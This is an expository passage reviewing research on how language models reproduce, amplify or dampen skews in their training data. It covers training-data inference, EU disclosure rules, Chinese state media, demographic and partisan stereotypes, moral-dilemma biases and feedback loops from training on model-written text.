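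They judge the result by training a model on the selected documents. On AG News, which involves sorting news stories by subject, a model trained on randomly chosen documents was right 65% of the time and one trained on the selected documents was right 80% of the time, against a benchmark of 88%. In another test, they used a model that its developers had fine-tuned on web documents. The selection lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 3.3 to 2.3, compared with 2.0 for the comparison model. The selected text closed about two thirds of the gap in the first test and three quarters in the second.

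Texts can have similar effects on a model without having the same skew. A few strongly partisan articles might move the weights about as far as many mild ones, so the proportion of partisan articles in the selection could be far from the proportion in the actual training text. Morris and colleagues measured performance, not these proportions. Their method is also better suited to tuning data than to pretraining text. Companies often release a base model together with its tuned version, but the natural starting point for pretraining is a set of random weights that nobody publishes.

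Related work estimates a property of the training data without recovering any documents. In the usual approach, which Hayase and colleagues describe, researchers train many models on datasets with different values of the property. They then train a separate program to recognise the value from a model's behaviour or weights. For political text, they could train three groups of models, on data that is 50%, 60% and 70% left-leaning respectively, and see which group the model with undisclosed data resembles most.

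Researchers can estimate the skew of undisclosed training text by training other models on text whose skew is known and measuring how their output depends on it. This avoids the circularity of free sampling, which assumes that relationship. But it only works if the undisclosed model responds to its data as the others do, which requires similar training. That is realistic for fine-tuning. *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (2025) introduced a benchmark called PropInfer and two methods that extract properties of a whole dataset from models fine-tuned on it. For pretraining, researchers would need to train many large models from scratch and guess the developer's methods. Hayase and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet studied this kind of inference for the pretraining data of language models.

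### What European law requires developers to publish

The simplest solution would be for developers to disclose the shares. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, including those behind the main assistants, to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form of the summary. The summary must cover every stage of training, including post-training, and one of its stated purposes is to help researchers assess a model's limitations and risks.

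The amount of detail depends on the source:

| Type of data | What the provider must publish |
| --- | --- |
| All text together | One of three size ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion |
| Large public datasets | Name and link for each |
| Pages the provider collected from the web | A description, and the names of the top 10% of domains by amount of text |
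| Text licensed from rights holders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
| Users' conversations with the model | Whether the provider trained on them |
| Text written by other models | The names of those models, if they are on the market |

Smaller companies may list the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The notice states that providers don't have to reveal the exact mix of their sources, which the European Commission treats as a trade secret.

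Nobody can calculate an opinion's share of the training text from a summary that omits how much text came from each source. If a list of domains includes 80 left-leaning news sites and 20 right-leaning ones, and each site supplied the same amount of text, 80% of the news text would come from left-leaning sites. If each right-leaning site supplied five times as much as each left-leaning one, the figure would be 80 / (80 + 100), or 44%. Similarly, a researcher could download and label the public datasets but wouldn't know how much of the training text came from each one, and would know nothing about the licensed text.

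A summary helps with proxies by showing which public datasets to label and whether licensed text, user conversations or model-written text could make the estimate inaccurate. Providers should also describe national, regional or demographic features of the data, but only where this information is relevant, practicable and readily available. The template doesn't mention political or moral positions.

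Few companies had published a summary of their training content by January 2026. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found four: for SmolLM3 by Hugging Face, the Swiss model family Apertus, the Polish model Bielik, and a model by Bria AI. It found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Microsoft's Phi-4 came with a file that resembled the template but left out whole sections. More summaries may have appeared since, because the EU's AI Office was due to begin enforcing the rules on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 for models they released before August 2025.

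Blankvoort and colleagues graded each summary on up to 242 points. Apertus came out best, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. The grades measure how well a company completed the template, not how much someone can learn about the data. For example, the template requires very little information about licensed data, and Bria AI's summary scored 87% for transparency and 95% for usefulness even though the company trained its model only on such data.

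### Chinese state media as a worked case

None of these methods can reliably measure how common each opinion is in an undisclosed corpus, but using several together can show where a model's lean comes from. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines a proxy corpus, a training experiment and tests of commercial models to study how Chinese state media affects what models write about China.

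One study searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public corpus of web text, for wording from Chinese state media articles. It used 530,694 newspaper articles based on scripts from the central government and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of Xi Jinping. A document counted as a match if its five-word sequences overlapped enough with those of a state article. About 3.1 million of the roughly 189 million Chinese documents matched (1.64%), about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%.

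Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest had spread to other parts of the web, so a researcher who looked for matches only on those known sites would have found matching text in 0.2% of the corpus instead of 1.64%. Relying on web addresses can also lead to an overcount. Government and court sites supplied 1.65% of the documents, almost the same as the overall share of matches, but most of those documents can't have matched because so few matches were on official sites.

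Even an accurate count of matches measures shared wording rather than opinion. A critical article may quote an official statement at length, and a blogger may praise the government in original words. Waight and colleagues point out that they captured only part of the state's influence on the media. To use CulturaX as a baseline for amplification, someone would have to label whether its documents about, for example, Xi Jinping are favourable to him.

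Waight and colleagues then looked for traces of the state articles in commercial models. They chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the articles, gave the models the first ten words of each, and checked whether the models produced something close to the rest. Five GPT and Claude models did so for 3% to almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from the rest of CulturaX. The models therefore probably trained on such text, though the test can't measure how much.

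The researchers took Llama 2 13B, which had seen very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents: scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar subjects, or ordinary web text. After the model had trained on only 6,400 scripted articles, GPT-4o judged its answers to Chinese questions more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two sets shifted answers in the same direction, but less strongly. This is good evidence that scripted articles can shift a model more than additional Chinese text alone would.

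The 80% is a share of comparisons, so it doesn't measure how much more favourable the answers became, and every change could have been slight. It also doesn't show whether the answers were more favourable than the articles, as amplification would require. The articles were added at the end of the model's training, when text probably has more influence, and Waight and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how closely this resembles commercial training.

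Nine research assistants compared the answers that GPT-3.5, a commercial model, gave to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which answer was which. On questions about China, they chose the answer to the Chinese version as more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. When a language model judged the answers instead, the figures for questions about China were 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o, 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude Opus.

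Comparing two languages within one model is a useful method when the training corpus is undisclosed, because some effects of post-training should be the same in both. But Chinese text might be friendlier to China than English text even without state control. To address this, the researchers asked models about 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. The less free a country's press was, the more favourable models were to its government in that language relative to English. This supports state control as an explanation, but it is only a correlation, and the researchers say that no single piece of their evidence is decisive.

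The case is persuasive evidence that training text influences models, but it doesn't settle whether they amplify the text's skew. The larger models favoured China more in Chinese, which could mean that they exaggerate the skew of their Chinese training text or that they reproduce it more accurately than the smaller models do. To tell which, we would need to know the share of favourable text in the companies' own corpora.

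### When the corpus share is only a range

An exact share isn't always necessary. Suppose researchers can read 85% of the political documents in a corpus, find that 64.7% of them lean left, and know nothing about the rest. If all the unread documents lean right, the whole corpus is 0.85 × 64.7 = 55% left-leaning. If they all lean left, it is 55 + 15 = 70%. Subtracting both limits from the model's output gives a range for the change:

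| Left share of the output | Change from the corpus, in points | What the model does to the skew |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 84% | +14 to +29 | amplifies it |
| 72% | +2 to +17 | amplifies it |
| 65% | −5 to +10 | could amplify, reproduce or dampen it |
| 52% | −18 to −3 | dampens it |
| 40% | −30 to −15 | reverses it |

If the skew of the training text is estimated to be between 55% and 70%, only an output above 70% can be called amplified. With the middle of the range, 62.5%, as the baseline, an output of 65% would appear to amplify the skew by 2.5 points, when it could dampen it by 5. An output of 72% would amplify the skew, but by anywhere from 2 to 17 points.

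The output share also has a margin of error because it comes from a limited number of texts. For the whole 95% confidence interval to lie above 70%, the measured share must be at least 79% with 100 texts, about 74.3% with 400 and about 72.8% with 1,000. Dampening is harder to establish because the corpus may be only 5 points from an even split. With 400 texts, the measured share would have to fall all the way to 50%. Errors in labelling the documents would widen all of these margins.

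*SoK* mentions that knowledge of a dataset can be usefully expressed as the number of its records that would reveal as much. A range from 55 to 70% is about as informative as a random sample of 160 political documents from the corpus. A developer could give the share to within about 2 points by labelling 2,000 such documents and publishing only the totals. If political text were as rare as in Dolma 3, finding that many would mean drawing about 33,000 documents at random. If the result were 62.5%, a share of 66% in the model's output would then be enough to show amplification, provided the researchers had sampled enough of the model's texts.

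## Exaggeration measured against people and official statistics

When a model's training text is secret, researchers can still compare its output with surveys, psychology experiments and labour statistics, most of which are public. *Race and Gender in LLM-Generated Personas* (2025), for example, compares the people that four models invented for 41 occupations with US Bureau of Labor Statistics data. For some subjects, researchers have little alternative. Nobody has counted how often web text recommends doing nothing in a moral dilemma, but psychologists have asked people about such dilemmas for decades.

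Such comparisons can show that a model's output is more extreme than people are, but not that the model added the excess. The training text may already exaggerate, because people tend to write about what is striking. Suppose 20% of a party's supporters hold a strong view, and each of them writes five times as much as each of the others. They would write 56% of the texts (100 of every 180). A model that reproduced these texts exactly would express the strong view 56% of the time, 36 percentage points above the share of supporters who hold it. In Xu and colleagues' Supreme Court cases, the documents sometimes opposed what most respondents supported, which suggests that such gaps between text and opinion are real.

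### Younger women, online and in résumés

Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, examined online media as well as language models. US census data show no clear age difference between women and men in the workforce since 2009, but in online pictures women are younger than men. Female celebrities are on average 6.5 years younger than male ones in photographs from IMDb, a film and television database, and 5.35 years younger in a set of celebrity pictures from Google.

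A comparison by industry is more useful because celebrities are not a fair sample of workers. The researchers matched 867 categories in Google's image results, such as "doctor" and "banker", with census occupations. In production and service work, women were older than men in every census year examined, but men looked older in the images. Online media therefore reversed a real age difference before any language model was involved.

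GPT-2 Large, an early base model from OpenAI, makes a similar association. Across 3,495 words for kinds of people, the words it associates more with men also tend to be the ones it associates more with old age, with a correlation of 0.87. In the census, an occupation's share of women has no correlation with its median age. GPT-2 had no post-training, so the association must come from its training text or from how pretraining handled it. The correlation doesn't give an age gap in years, so it can't show whether the model exaggerated a pattern in that text.

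Guilbeault and colleagues then tested GPT-4o mini, a post-trained model used in ChatGPT. They had it write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations, using men's and women's names chosen to suggest similar ages. Applicants with women's names were 1.6 years younger than those with men's names and had 0.9 fewer years of experience. When the model chose the applicant's gender itself, the women were 1.3 years younger.

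This is amplification relative to the census, but it may not be relative to people's beliefs. In an experiment with 459 Americans, participants who saw no pictures of the occupations guessed that workers were 2.15 years younger on average in occupations they believed were mostly female. That gap is larger than ChatGPT's, although the participants estimated the average age in an occupation, while ChatGPT's figure is for the age of a single applicant.

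OpenAI doesn't disclose the corpus or the tuning data of GPT-4o mini, so either could explain the gap. The GPT-2 result makes the corpus the more likely source. When Guilbeault and colleagues write that ChatGPT amplifies the bias, they partly mean that it spreads the bias to its many users.

### A real difference, overstated

Many stereotypes start from a real difference, although the census gives little support to the stereotype that women are young. According to the "kernel of truth" account, people overstate such a difference because the most distinctive type of group member comes to mind first. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, give the example of red hair. Only about 10% of people of Irish descent have it, but people think of the Irish as red-haired because the worldwide figure is under 2%.

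The account measures how distinctive an attribute is by its representativeness:

representativeness = P(attribute | group) / P(attribute | comparison group)

For Irish red hair, this is more than 5. The next table applies the formula to two parties, with invented answers to a question about health insurance. The scale runs from 1 (a government plan for everyone) to 7 (private insurance only).

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Representativeness for Republicans | Republicans as imagined |
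| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40% | 15% | 0.38 | 3% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 1 | 28% |
| 7 | 10% | 35% | 3.5 | 69% |

The most common Republican answer is 4, but the most representative one is 7. The last column shows the distribution someone would imagine if they gave each answer extra weight in proportion to its representativeness. Its values are the real Republican shares multiplied by the ratios, then rescaled to add up to 100%. The imagined Republican average is 5.97, compared with a real average of 4.6.

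Jeoung and colleagues express this kind of overstatement as a single number, γ:

believed average = real average + γ × (real average − other group's real average)

The Democrats in the table average 3.1, so the real gap is 1.5 and γ is (5.97 − 4.6) / 1.5 = 0.91. γ is zero when the belief is accurate, positive when it places the group too far from the other one, and negative when it places the group too close. If the same γ applies to both parties, the believed gap is 1 + 2γ times the real one.

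### Models' pictures of the two parties

Jeoung and colleagues used ten questions from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running survey. They asked six models where the Democratic and Republican parties stand on each question, and compared the models' answers with survey respondents' guesses. The baseline for both was where Democrats and Republicans placed themselves. The researchers also used a questionnaire on moral values such as loyalty and fairness, which 919 people had filled in, but they had no human guesses about the parties for it.

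| Source of the prediction | γ on ANES | γ on the moral questionnaire |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Survey respondents | 0.44 | |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.59 | −0.33 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.66 | 0.27 |
| Gemini Pro | 1.66 | 0.45 |

On ANES, people overstated the parties' positions and every model overstated them more. Some of these differences could be due to chance, because there were only ten questions and the standard deviations range from 0.71 to 2.19. The model that overstated the positions least can't be reliably distinguished from the human respondents. Its figures may also contain a copying error, because the article gives the same average and standard deviation for Llama 3 8B on a different measure.

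The size of γ also depends on how far apart the parties really are. If they differ by only 0.2 points and a model places Republicans 0.3 points too high, γ is 1.5, even though the error is small on a seven-point scale. A few questions on which the parties nearly agree could therefore make the average γ large.

The questions also differed, since party members gave their own positions and the models gave the party's position. If Republican politicians are more conservative than Republican voters, a model that described the politicians accurately would still have a positive γ. The human guesses are a fairer baseline because those respondents answered the same question about the party as the models did.

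On the moral questionnaire, two models didn't exaggerate the Republican position. Llama 2 70B was almost exactly right on average. Llama 3 8B placed Republicans closer to Democrats than they really are, particularly by scoring them too low on authority, loyalty and purity.

On a second measure, some models are again less extreme than people. The measure divides the representativeness of the most representative answer in a set of predictions by the share of the group that really gives that answer. For the real answers in the invented table, this is 3.5 / 0.35 = 10. If both parties are imagined by the same rule, it rises to about 110. On ANES, the real survey answers score 18 and GPT-4's score 115, but Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 72B score only 11. These two models overstated the average Republican position, but their most representative answers separated the parties less sharply than the real answers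 did.

Prompt wording made a large difference for some models. When Jeoung and colleagues added a two-sentence explanation of this habit of thought to the prompt, GPT-4's score fell from 115 to 27. Since this small change removed so much of the exaggeration, a fixed property of the corpus can't account for all of it. The corpus may still be the source of the stereotype that appears under the default prompt.

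GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini Pro are post-trained models with undisclosed training text, so the study can't determine whether the exaggeration comes from that text or from post-training. News and commentary about political parties probably focus on their disagreements, in which case the training text would already exaggerate the differences between them. Post-training could also strengthen the exaggeration if raters favor stereotypical answers because they seem familiar.

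### Caricatures of survey respondents

Some researchers use models as stand-ins for people, for instance by asking a model to answer a survey as a Republican of a certain age. *CoMPosT* (2023) describes how such a simulation can become a caricature, which exaggerates the simulated person's defining characteristics in a way that makes the person easier to identify. A distortion that makes the person unrecognisable is not a caricature.

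The health insurance example has both features. In a group with equal numbers of real Democrats and Republicans, someone who answers 7 is a Republican 78% of the time. If we use the rule above to imagine both parties, that rises to 97%. The imagined answers also vary less. Of 100 real Republicans, 15 want a government plan, compared with only 3 of 100 imagined ones. A simulated poll could therefore correctly identify which party is more conservative and still understate how much its supporters disagree with one another.

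*CoMPosT* defines exaggeration relative to a response that simply addresses the topic, not relative to survey answers or a corpus. Any stage of training could produce a caricature. Text about a group may focus on its most recognisable members, pretraining may merge the group's varied opinions, and post-training often narrows a model's output further.

### Doing nothing in moral dilemmas

Exaggeration can also be measured against a bias in people's judgement. People often judge harm caused by action as worse than equal harm allowed by inaction, which psychologists call omission bias. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that models show this bias more strongly than people do.

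In the first of four studies, 285 people from a representative US sample and four post-trained models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 Instruct) responded to 22 problems. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work, and nine set self-interest against the good of a group. The models endorsed inaction in the dilemmas more often than people did, and they were more altruistic than people in the group problems.

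The models' altruism depended heavily on the wording. In a dilemma about a job that you hate but that helps many people, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant changing nothing.

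The models also tended to answer "no" whatever the question. 404 Media reports that, on everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum, the average difference between "yes" and "no" was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the four models. Separating this tendency from omission bias requires questions in which "yes" means doing nothing. A model that always says "no" picks inaction when asked "Do you quit?" but action when asked "Do you stay?", so across both wordings it shows no preference for inaction.

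A larger follow-up, *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026), doesn't make this separation. It criticises the earlier work for relying on 13 dilemmas and introduces 218 scenarios, each in two versions. For example, in one version a friend waits for your word before putting down an injured deer, and in the other the friend will do it unless you stop them. A model counts as biased if it answers "no" both times, because it then accepts opposite outcomes just to avoid acting. But "no" means inaction in both versions, so a model that answered "no" to every question would also get the highest possible bias score.

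Among eight models, the share of scenarios with this pattern ranged from 6.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55.0% for Gemma 3 12B. Random answers would give 25%. Within each family, larger models had lower rates. For Llama 3.1, the rate was 49.1% for the 8-billion-parameter version and 11.0% for the 70-billion-parameter version. Lee and colleagues selected scenarios on which different moral theories disagree, which raised the average rate to about 30%, compared with 17% in a random sample of their full set. They collected no human answers to the scenarios, so these rates can't be used to tell whether any model has this pattern more often than people do.

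In their last study, Cheung and colleagues tested where the biases come from by comparing the base version of Llama 3.1, the chatbot version, and Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*). Only the chatbot version had strong omission and yes–no biases. This suggests that the biases come from post-training for chatbots in particular, since Centaur had also received further training.

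If that is right, the biases are "amplified" relative to people's but not relative to the training text. A bias that is absent from the base model and appears after chatbot tuning is a new skew, even though it runs in the same direction as a human one. But the evidence comes from one model family, and base models are hard to test with questions. A base model that answered "yes" and "no" at random would show neither bias, whatever its training text contained.

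Models' answers to moral tests can also depend on how the options are presented. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' answers, and they argue that this undermines earlier conclusions about models' moral judgements. This is less of a problem for results that hold across several wordings, such as Cheung and colleagues' main findings.

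### Kinder than the people they imitate

A model's preference for altruism and for avoiding harm may be part of a wider pattern. In the August preprint *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared models with real respondents on 406 questions from three large surveys and an experiment on decisions about risk. They gave the model each respondent's demographic profile and asked it to answer as that person. They sorted the questions into six categories, including harm aversion, helping others and social desirability (the wish to look good).

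Their main score orders the answers to each question from least to most benevolent, numbers them, and calculates

benevolence bias = (model's average answer − people's average answer) / number of options

Suppose people's answers are split 20, 30, 30 and 20% across the four options, and the model's are split 10, 20, 40 and 30%. The averages are 2.5 and 2.9, so the score is 0.1.

The average bias across all models and categories was much smaller, at 0.027, or about a tenth of a step on a four-option question. Harm aversion had the highest average, 0.066, followed by social desirability at 0.059. Survey respondents also like to look good, so the models' excess on social desirability is in addition to any such bias in the human answers.

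The direction of the scores was fairly consistent. The article's text reports positive scores in 83 of 108 cases for 18 models, but its table lists 23 models, with positive scores in 103 of 138 cases. All 23 models in the table scored positive on social desirability, and 22 did on harm aversion.

The other 35 scores are negative, meaning the model gave less benevolent answers than people did. GPT-5.4 nano scored −0.069 on helping others and Gemma 3 27B scored −0.050, though both had positive scores on social desirability and harm aversion. Most models also scored below people on emotional softening, the one category with no clear bias on average. A model with a negative score is less extreme than people if people's answers lean towards the kind end of the scale, and more extreme if they lean the other way.

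Changing the sampling temperature hardly affected the bias. For Qwen3 32B, the averages stayed nearly flat across the temperatures tested. For GPT-4.1 mini, no category's score moved more than 0.01 from its value at temperature 0, while the three highest scores were between 0.069 and 0.091. If the decoding rule had created the bias by favouring likely answers, it should have faded at higher temperatures.

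Li and colleagues conclude that the bias lies in the centre of the models' answers and not in the tails. That fits the result, but a flat line across temperatures can also have other causes. If a model gives one option a 99% probability for each simulated person, changing the temperature hardly changes its answers. Opposite changes for different people can also cancel out in the average.

Post-training is the most likely source of the bias toward benevolence. In the Qwen2.5 family, the tuned version was more benevolent than the base version at four of five sizes, with the largest increase at 32 billion parameters and a slight decrease at 3 billion. The bias also grew with size in the tuned Qwen3 models, starting near the human baseline at 0.6 billion. This result is ambiguous because a very small model may come close to the human average by answering almost at random. Nobody measured benevolence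 in the corpora, so the training text could also have contributed.

The correction that Li and colleagues propose gives another clue. They ask the model each question twice, once as a particular person and once simply as "a survey respondent", and adjust the first set of probabilities:

corrected probability ∝ probability as the person / (probability as any respondent)^α

At α = 0.5, Qwen3 32B's scores in all six categories came close to zero, and at α = 1 several fell below the human baseline. Since dividing by a denominator that is the same for every simulated person removes the bias, much of the bias is probably a shift that affects everyone alike, unlike the exaggerated contrast between the parties in Jeoung and colleagues' results.

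The models' answers may have a narrower range as well as a shifted average. Li and colleagues rewrote the profiles to describe selfish people who tolerate harm, and had three models play them. The answers became less benevolent in some categories, but they never fell below the average person's level of benevolence on social desirability, helping others or harm aversion. Li and colleagues infer that tuning has reduced the models' ability to imitate unkind people. One of their own results complicates this inference, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one of the three models, already scored slightly below people on helping others (−0.010) with ordinary profiles, and a malicious profile should not have raised its score.

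Two of the three surveys cover only the United States, and models can differ from people in opposite directions in different countries. *Scientists tested AI’s moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study in which models overestimated how much people in Western countries care about moral issues and underestimated it elsewhere. Averaging over all countries could partly cancel such errors.

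## What happens when models train on text written by models

People post model-written text on the web, and developers collect web text to train new models. If a model exaggerates a skew even slightly, the next model may learn the exaggerated version and exaggerate it again.

Suppose 60% of the cooks in a corpus are women and every new model multiplies the log-odds by 1.1. For a single choice between two tokens, sampling at a temperature of about 0.91 would do this. The first model makes 61% of its cooks women, a change that most studies would miss. If each later model trains only on the output of the one before, then

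log-odds after n rounds = 1.1ⁿ × ln(60 / 40)

which gives 65.8% women after five rounds and 74.1% after ten. Adding fresh human text with 60% women in every round slows the growth:

| Fresh human text in each round | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | In the long run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 61.0% | 65.8% | 74.1% | 100% |
| 10% | 61.0% | 64.6% | 68.7% | 81% |
| 50% | 61.0% | 62.0% | 62.1% | 62.1% |

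When half the training text is newly written by people, the share soon stops rising, because the human text lowers it by as much as the model's text raises it.

If each model reproduces its training text, the share stays at 60% apart from random variation. When each model writes 1,500 cooking scenes for the next, that variation typically moves the share by 1.3 points per round and by about 4 points over ten rounds, in either direction. If each model instead dampens the skew by multiplying the log-odds by 0.9, the share falls to 53.5% after ten rounds.

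Models can also push every corpus towards the same point. Suppose each model multiplies the log-odds by 0.9 and then adds 0.1 in favour of women. The two effects cancel at 73% women, so the share ends up there whether the first corpus had 60% women or 30%. The result then no longer depends on the human text, only on the models. *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* compares this kind of process to human culture, which each generation learns from the last.

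*Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data* (2025) looks at whether such loops reinforce a bias or bring it to a stable level. It follows three generations of training instructions written by Gemma 2 2B, a small post-trained model from Google, and varies the bias of the first set. Three generations may be too few to see a stable level. In the example above, the two corpora would still be far apart after three rounds, at 64% and 41% women.

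### How far feedback can go

In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) derived a limit on this growth. In their setup, the first training set contains only human examples. Each round adds m new human examples and k examples that the current model labelled or completed. A new model then trains from scratch on everything collected so far. The photographs or prompts always come from the same source, so the model affects only the labels or continuations.

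The limit depends on a property they call consistent calibration. A training method has it if the skew of a model's output differs from that of its training data by at most a small amount δ on average, whatever the skew of the data. Unlike ordinary calibration, it concerns the output after decoding. If δ doesn't grow as the data accumulates, the output never departs from the human data by more than

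(m + k) / m × δ

The fraction comes from a simple balance. Let h be the share of women in the human examples and s their share in the model's output. In the long run, the training data is a mixture of the two, and at worst the model adds δ to it:

s = (m × h + k × s) / (m + k) + δ

Solving for s gives s − h = δ × (m + k) / m. Feedback can therefore multiply the error of a single round by two if humans wrote half of the new data, by five if they wrote a fifth, and without limit if they wrote none.

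How a model chooses its output largely determines δ. Taori and Hashimoto imagine a dataset of photographs of healthcare workers, with twice as many nurses as doctors, in which the photographs don't show who is which. The most accurate classifier labels everyone a nurse. If it supplies 80% of the new labels, 93% of the new examples will be labeled as nurses. A model that draws labels at random in the proportions of its data labels two thirds of them as nurses, so the proportion stays the same.

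Their experiments mostly bear this out. The table gives results with 80% of the new examples coming from the model:

| Measure | Human data | First model | Last model | Rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women in imSitu activities that lean female | 70% | 90% | 97% | 16 |
| Toxic sentences, GPT-2 with top-p sampling | 23% | 14.5% | 14.5% | 13 |
| Toxic sentences, GPT-2 with beam search | 23% | 14.5% | 11.5% | 13 |
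| Quotation marks per text, top-p sampling | | 0.4 | 0.6 | 13 |
| Quotation marks per text, beam search | | 2.5 | 5.7 | 13 |

On imSitu, a dataset of photographs of activities, 20 of the 27 extra points appeared in the first model, before any feedback. With an error that large, the formula allows a departure of up to 100 points, so it excludes no possible result. Activities that lean male also became more male, so the existing skews grew in both directions.

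A classifier of small pictures, half of them dogs, was much more stable. After 90 rounds, its share of "dog" answers had risen by only 0.8 percentage points, or 0.3 when people supplied half of the new labels. This classifier always outputs its top label, but Taori and Hashimoto attribute its stability to an earlier finding that classifiers which fit their training data perfectly make mistakes in roughly the same proportions as the labels in that data, and so behave like samplers.

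The language test used GPT-2 small, fine-tuned in each round to complete sentences from the web. Beam search keeps the ten most promising continuations at every step and returns the most likely one, so it resembles a classifier more than a sampler. It made the model's overuse of quotation marks much worse, beyond the limit the formula gave. With both beam search and sampling, the model wrote less toxic text than people had, and feedback with beam search widened the gap. Taori and Hashimoto count any departure from the human data as amplification, but in this case the model increasingly dampened the toxicity found in that data.

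A model can also remain stable across rounds without matching the human text. With top-p sampling, the model's toxicity stayed 8.5 points below that of the human text from the first round to the last.

Training GPT-2 for five times as long, so that it nearly memorised its examples, cut the final number of quotation marks with beam search from 5.7 to 0.8. It also ruined the model for most purposes, raising perplexity on new text from 32 to 599. A quarter of the five-token sequences the model wrote came from its training data.

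### GPT-2 and the political news

Taori and Hashimoto didn't measure political leanings, but Wang, Wu and colleagues did in *Bias Amplification* (2024). They used GPT-2 and 1,518 US news articles from 2012 to 2018, split equally among outlets that the organisation AllSides rates as left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on these articles and called the result Generation 0. It wrote 1,518 new articles, which became the only training text for Generation 1, and so on up to Generation 10. To write each article, the model continued the title of a real one, and then each 64-token block of its body, for 64 tokens. The researchers joined these continuations without the original blocks. A classifier based on RoBERTa, an older language model, then labelled each article left, centre or right. On unseen human articles, the classifier had an F1 score (which combines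 precision and recall) of 0.92 out of 1.

| Model | Articles labelled right-leaning |
| --- | --- |
| Even split in the human articles | 33.3% |
| GPT-2 before fine-tuning | 46.8% |
| Generation 0 | 53.7% |
| Generation 6 (the peak) | 67.6% |

The share of right-leaning articles then levelled off. Centrist articles stayed at roughly a third, so left-leaning ones must have almost disappeared by Generation 6. The 14-point rise after Generation 0 is far too large to be due to chance in which articles were selected. But the 20-point gap between the human articles and Generation 0 is larger, and it arose before the model had trained on any of its own output.

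The classifier may account for part of both changes. It was trained on coherent articles, but GPT-2's articles were joined from fragments and were never fully coherent. They also got worse with each generation, a decline that researchers call model collapse. Wang and colleagues scored every sentence from 0 (noise) to 3 (clear). In one example, a human article about Islamic State scored 2.81, while Generation 0's version scored 2.58 and Generation 10's scored 1.24. In another, Generation 10 mostly repeated the words "the president", which express no political leaning, but the classifier gave the text a 58% probability of being right-leaning and 41% of being centrist. If the classifier tends to label broken text "right", the decline in quality would look like a drift to the right. Researchers could test this by running the classifier on articles from all three groups after scrambling them or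 filling them with repetitions.

Wang and colleagues also made the model's output deterministic, instead of sampling, so that others could reproduce it. Taori and Hashimoto found that feedback was less stable without sampling, so the same experiment with ordinary sampling might show a smaller drift or none.

GPT-2 is also tiny by current standards. The researchers chose it to make training 66 versions feasible. These form six series of 11 generations, which matches one run for each condition they describe, so the variation between repeat runs is unknown. The experiment shows that repeated training on model output, with no human text, can move a small model a long way from balanced data, at least as measured by one classifier. It gives no reason to expect other models to drift right, and Wang and colleagues cite several studies that found current assistants leaning left.

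### Three attempts to stop the drift

Wang and colleagues tested three countermeasures. For overfitting, a remedy taken from Taori and Hashimoto, they trained for 25 passes through the data instead of five. This reduced the drift in early generations but not in later ones, and the text deteriorated faster. Preservation kept a random 10% of the real articles in every round, and accumulation kept all earlier training sets. By Generation 10, 41.9% of the articles leaned right with preservation and 42.7% with accumulation, both lower than in Generation 0. The text stayed readable with both methods.

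In the first version of their paper, Wang and colleagues concluded that preservation and accumulation effectively reduce both amplification and collapse. They limit that claim in the latest version because of a second experiment, which began with 1,518 centrist articles. Preservation again kept the text readable, but the share of centrist articles rose from 72.9% in Generation 0 to 88.2% in Generation 10. The abstract published in December 2025 states that amplification persists even when collapse is under control.

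The second experiment only weakly supports that statement. All of the human articles were centrist, so a model that reproduced them would write 100% centrist articles. Generation 10 wrote 88.2% centrist articles, which is closer to 100% than Generation 0 came, and it was trained on more human articles in every round. The share rose only relative to Generation 0, which hadn't fully learned its data.

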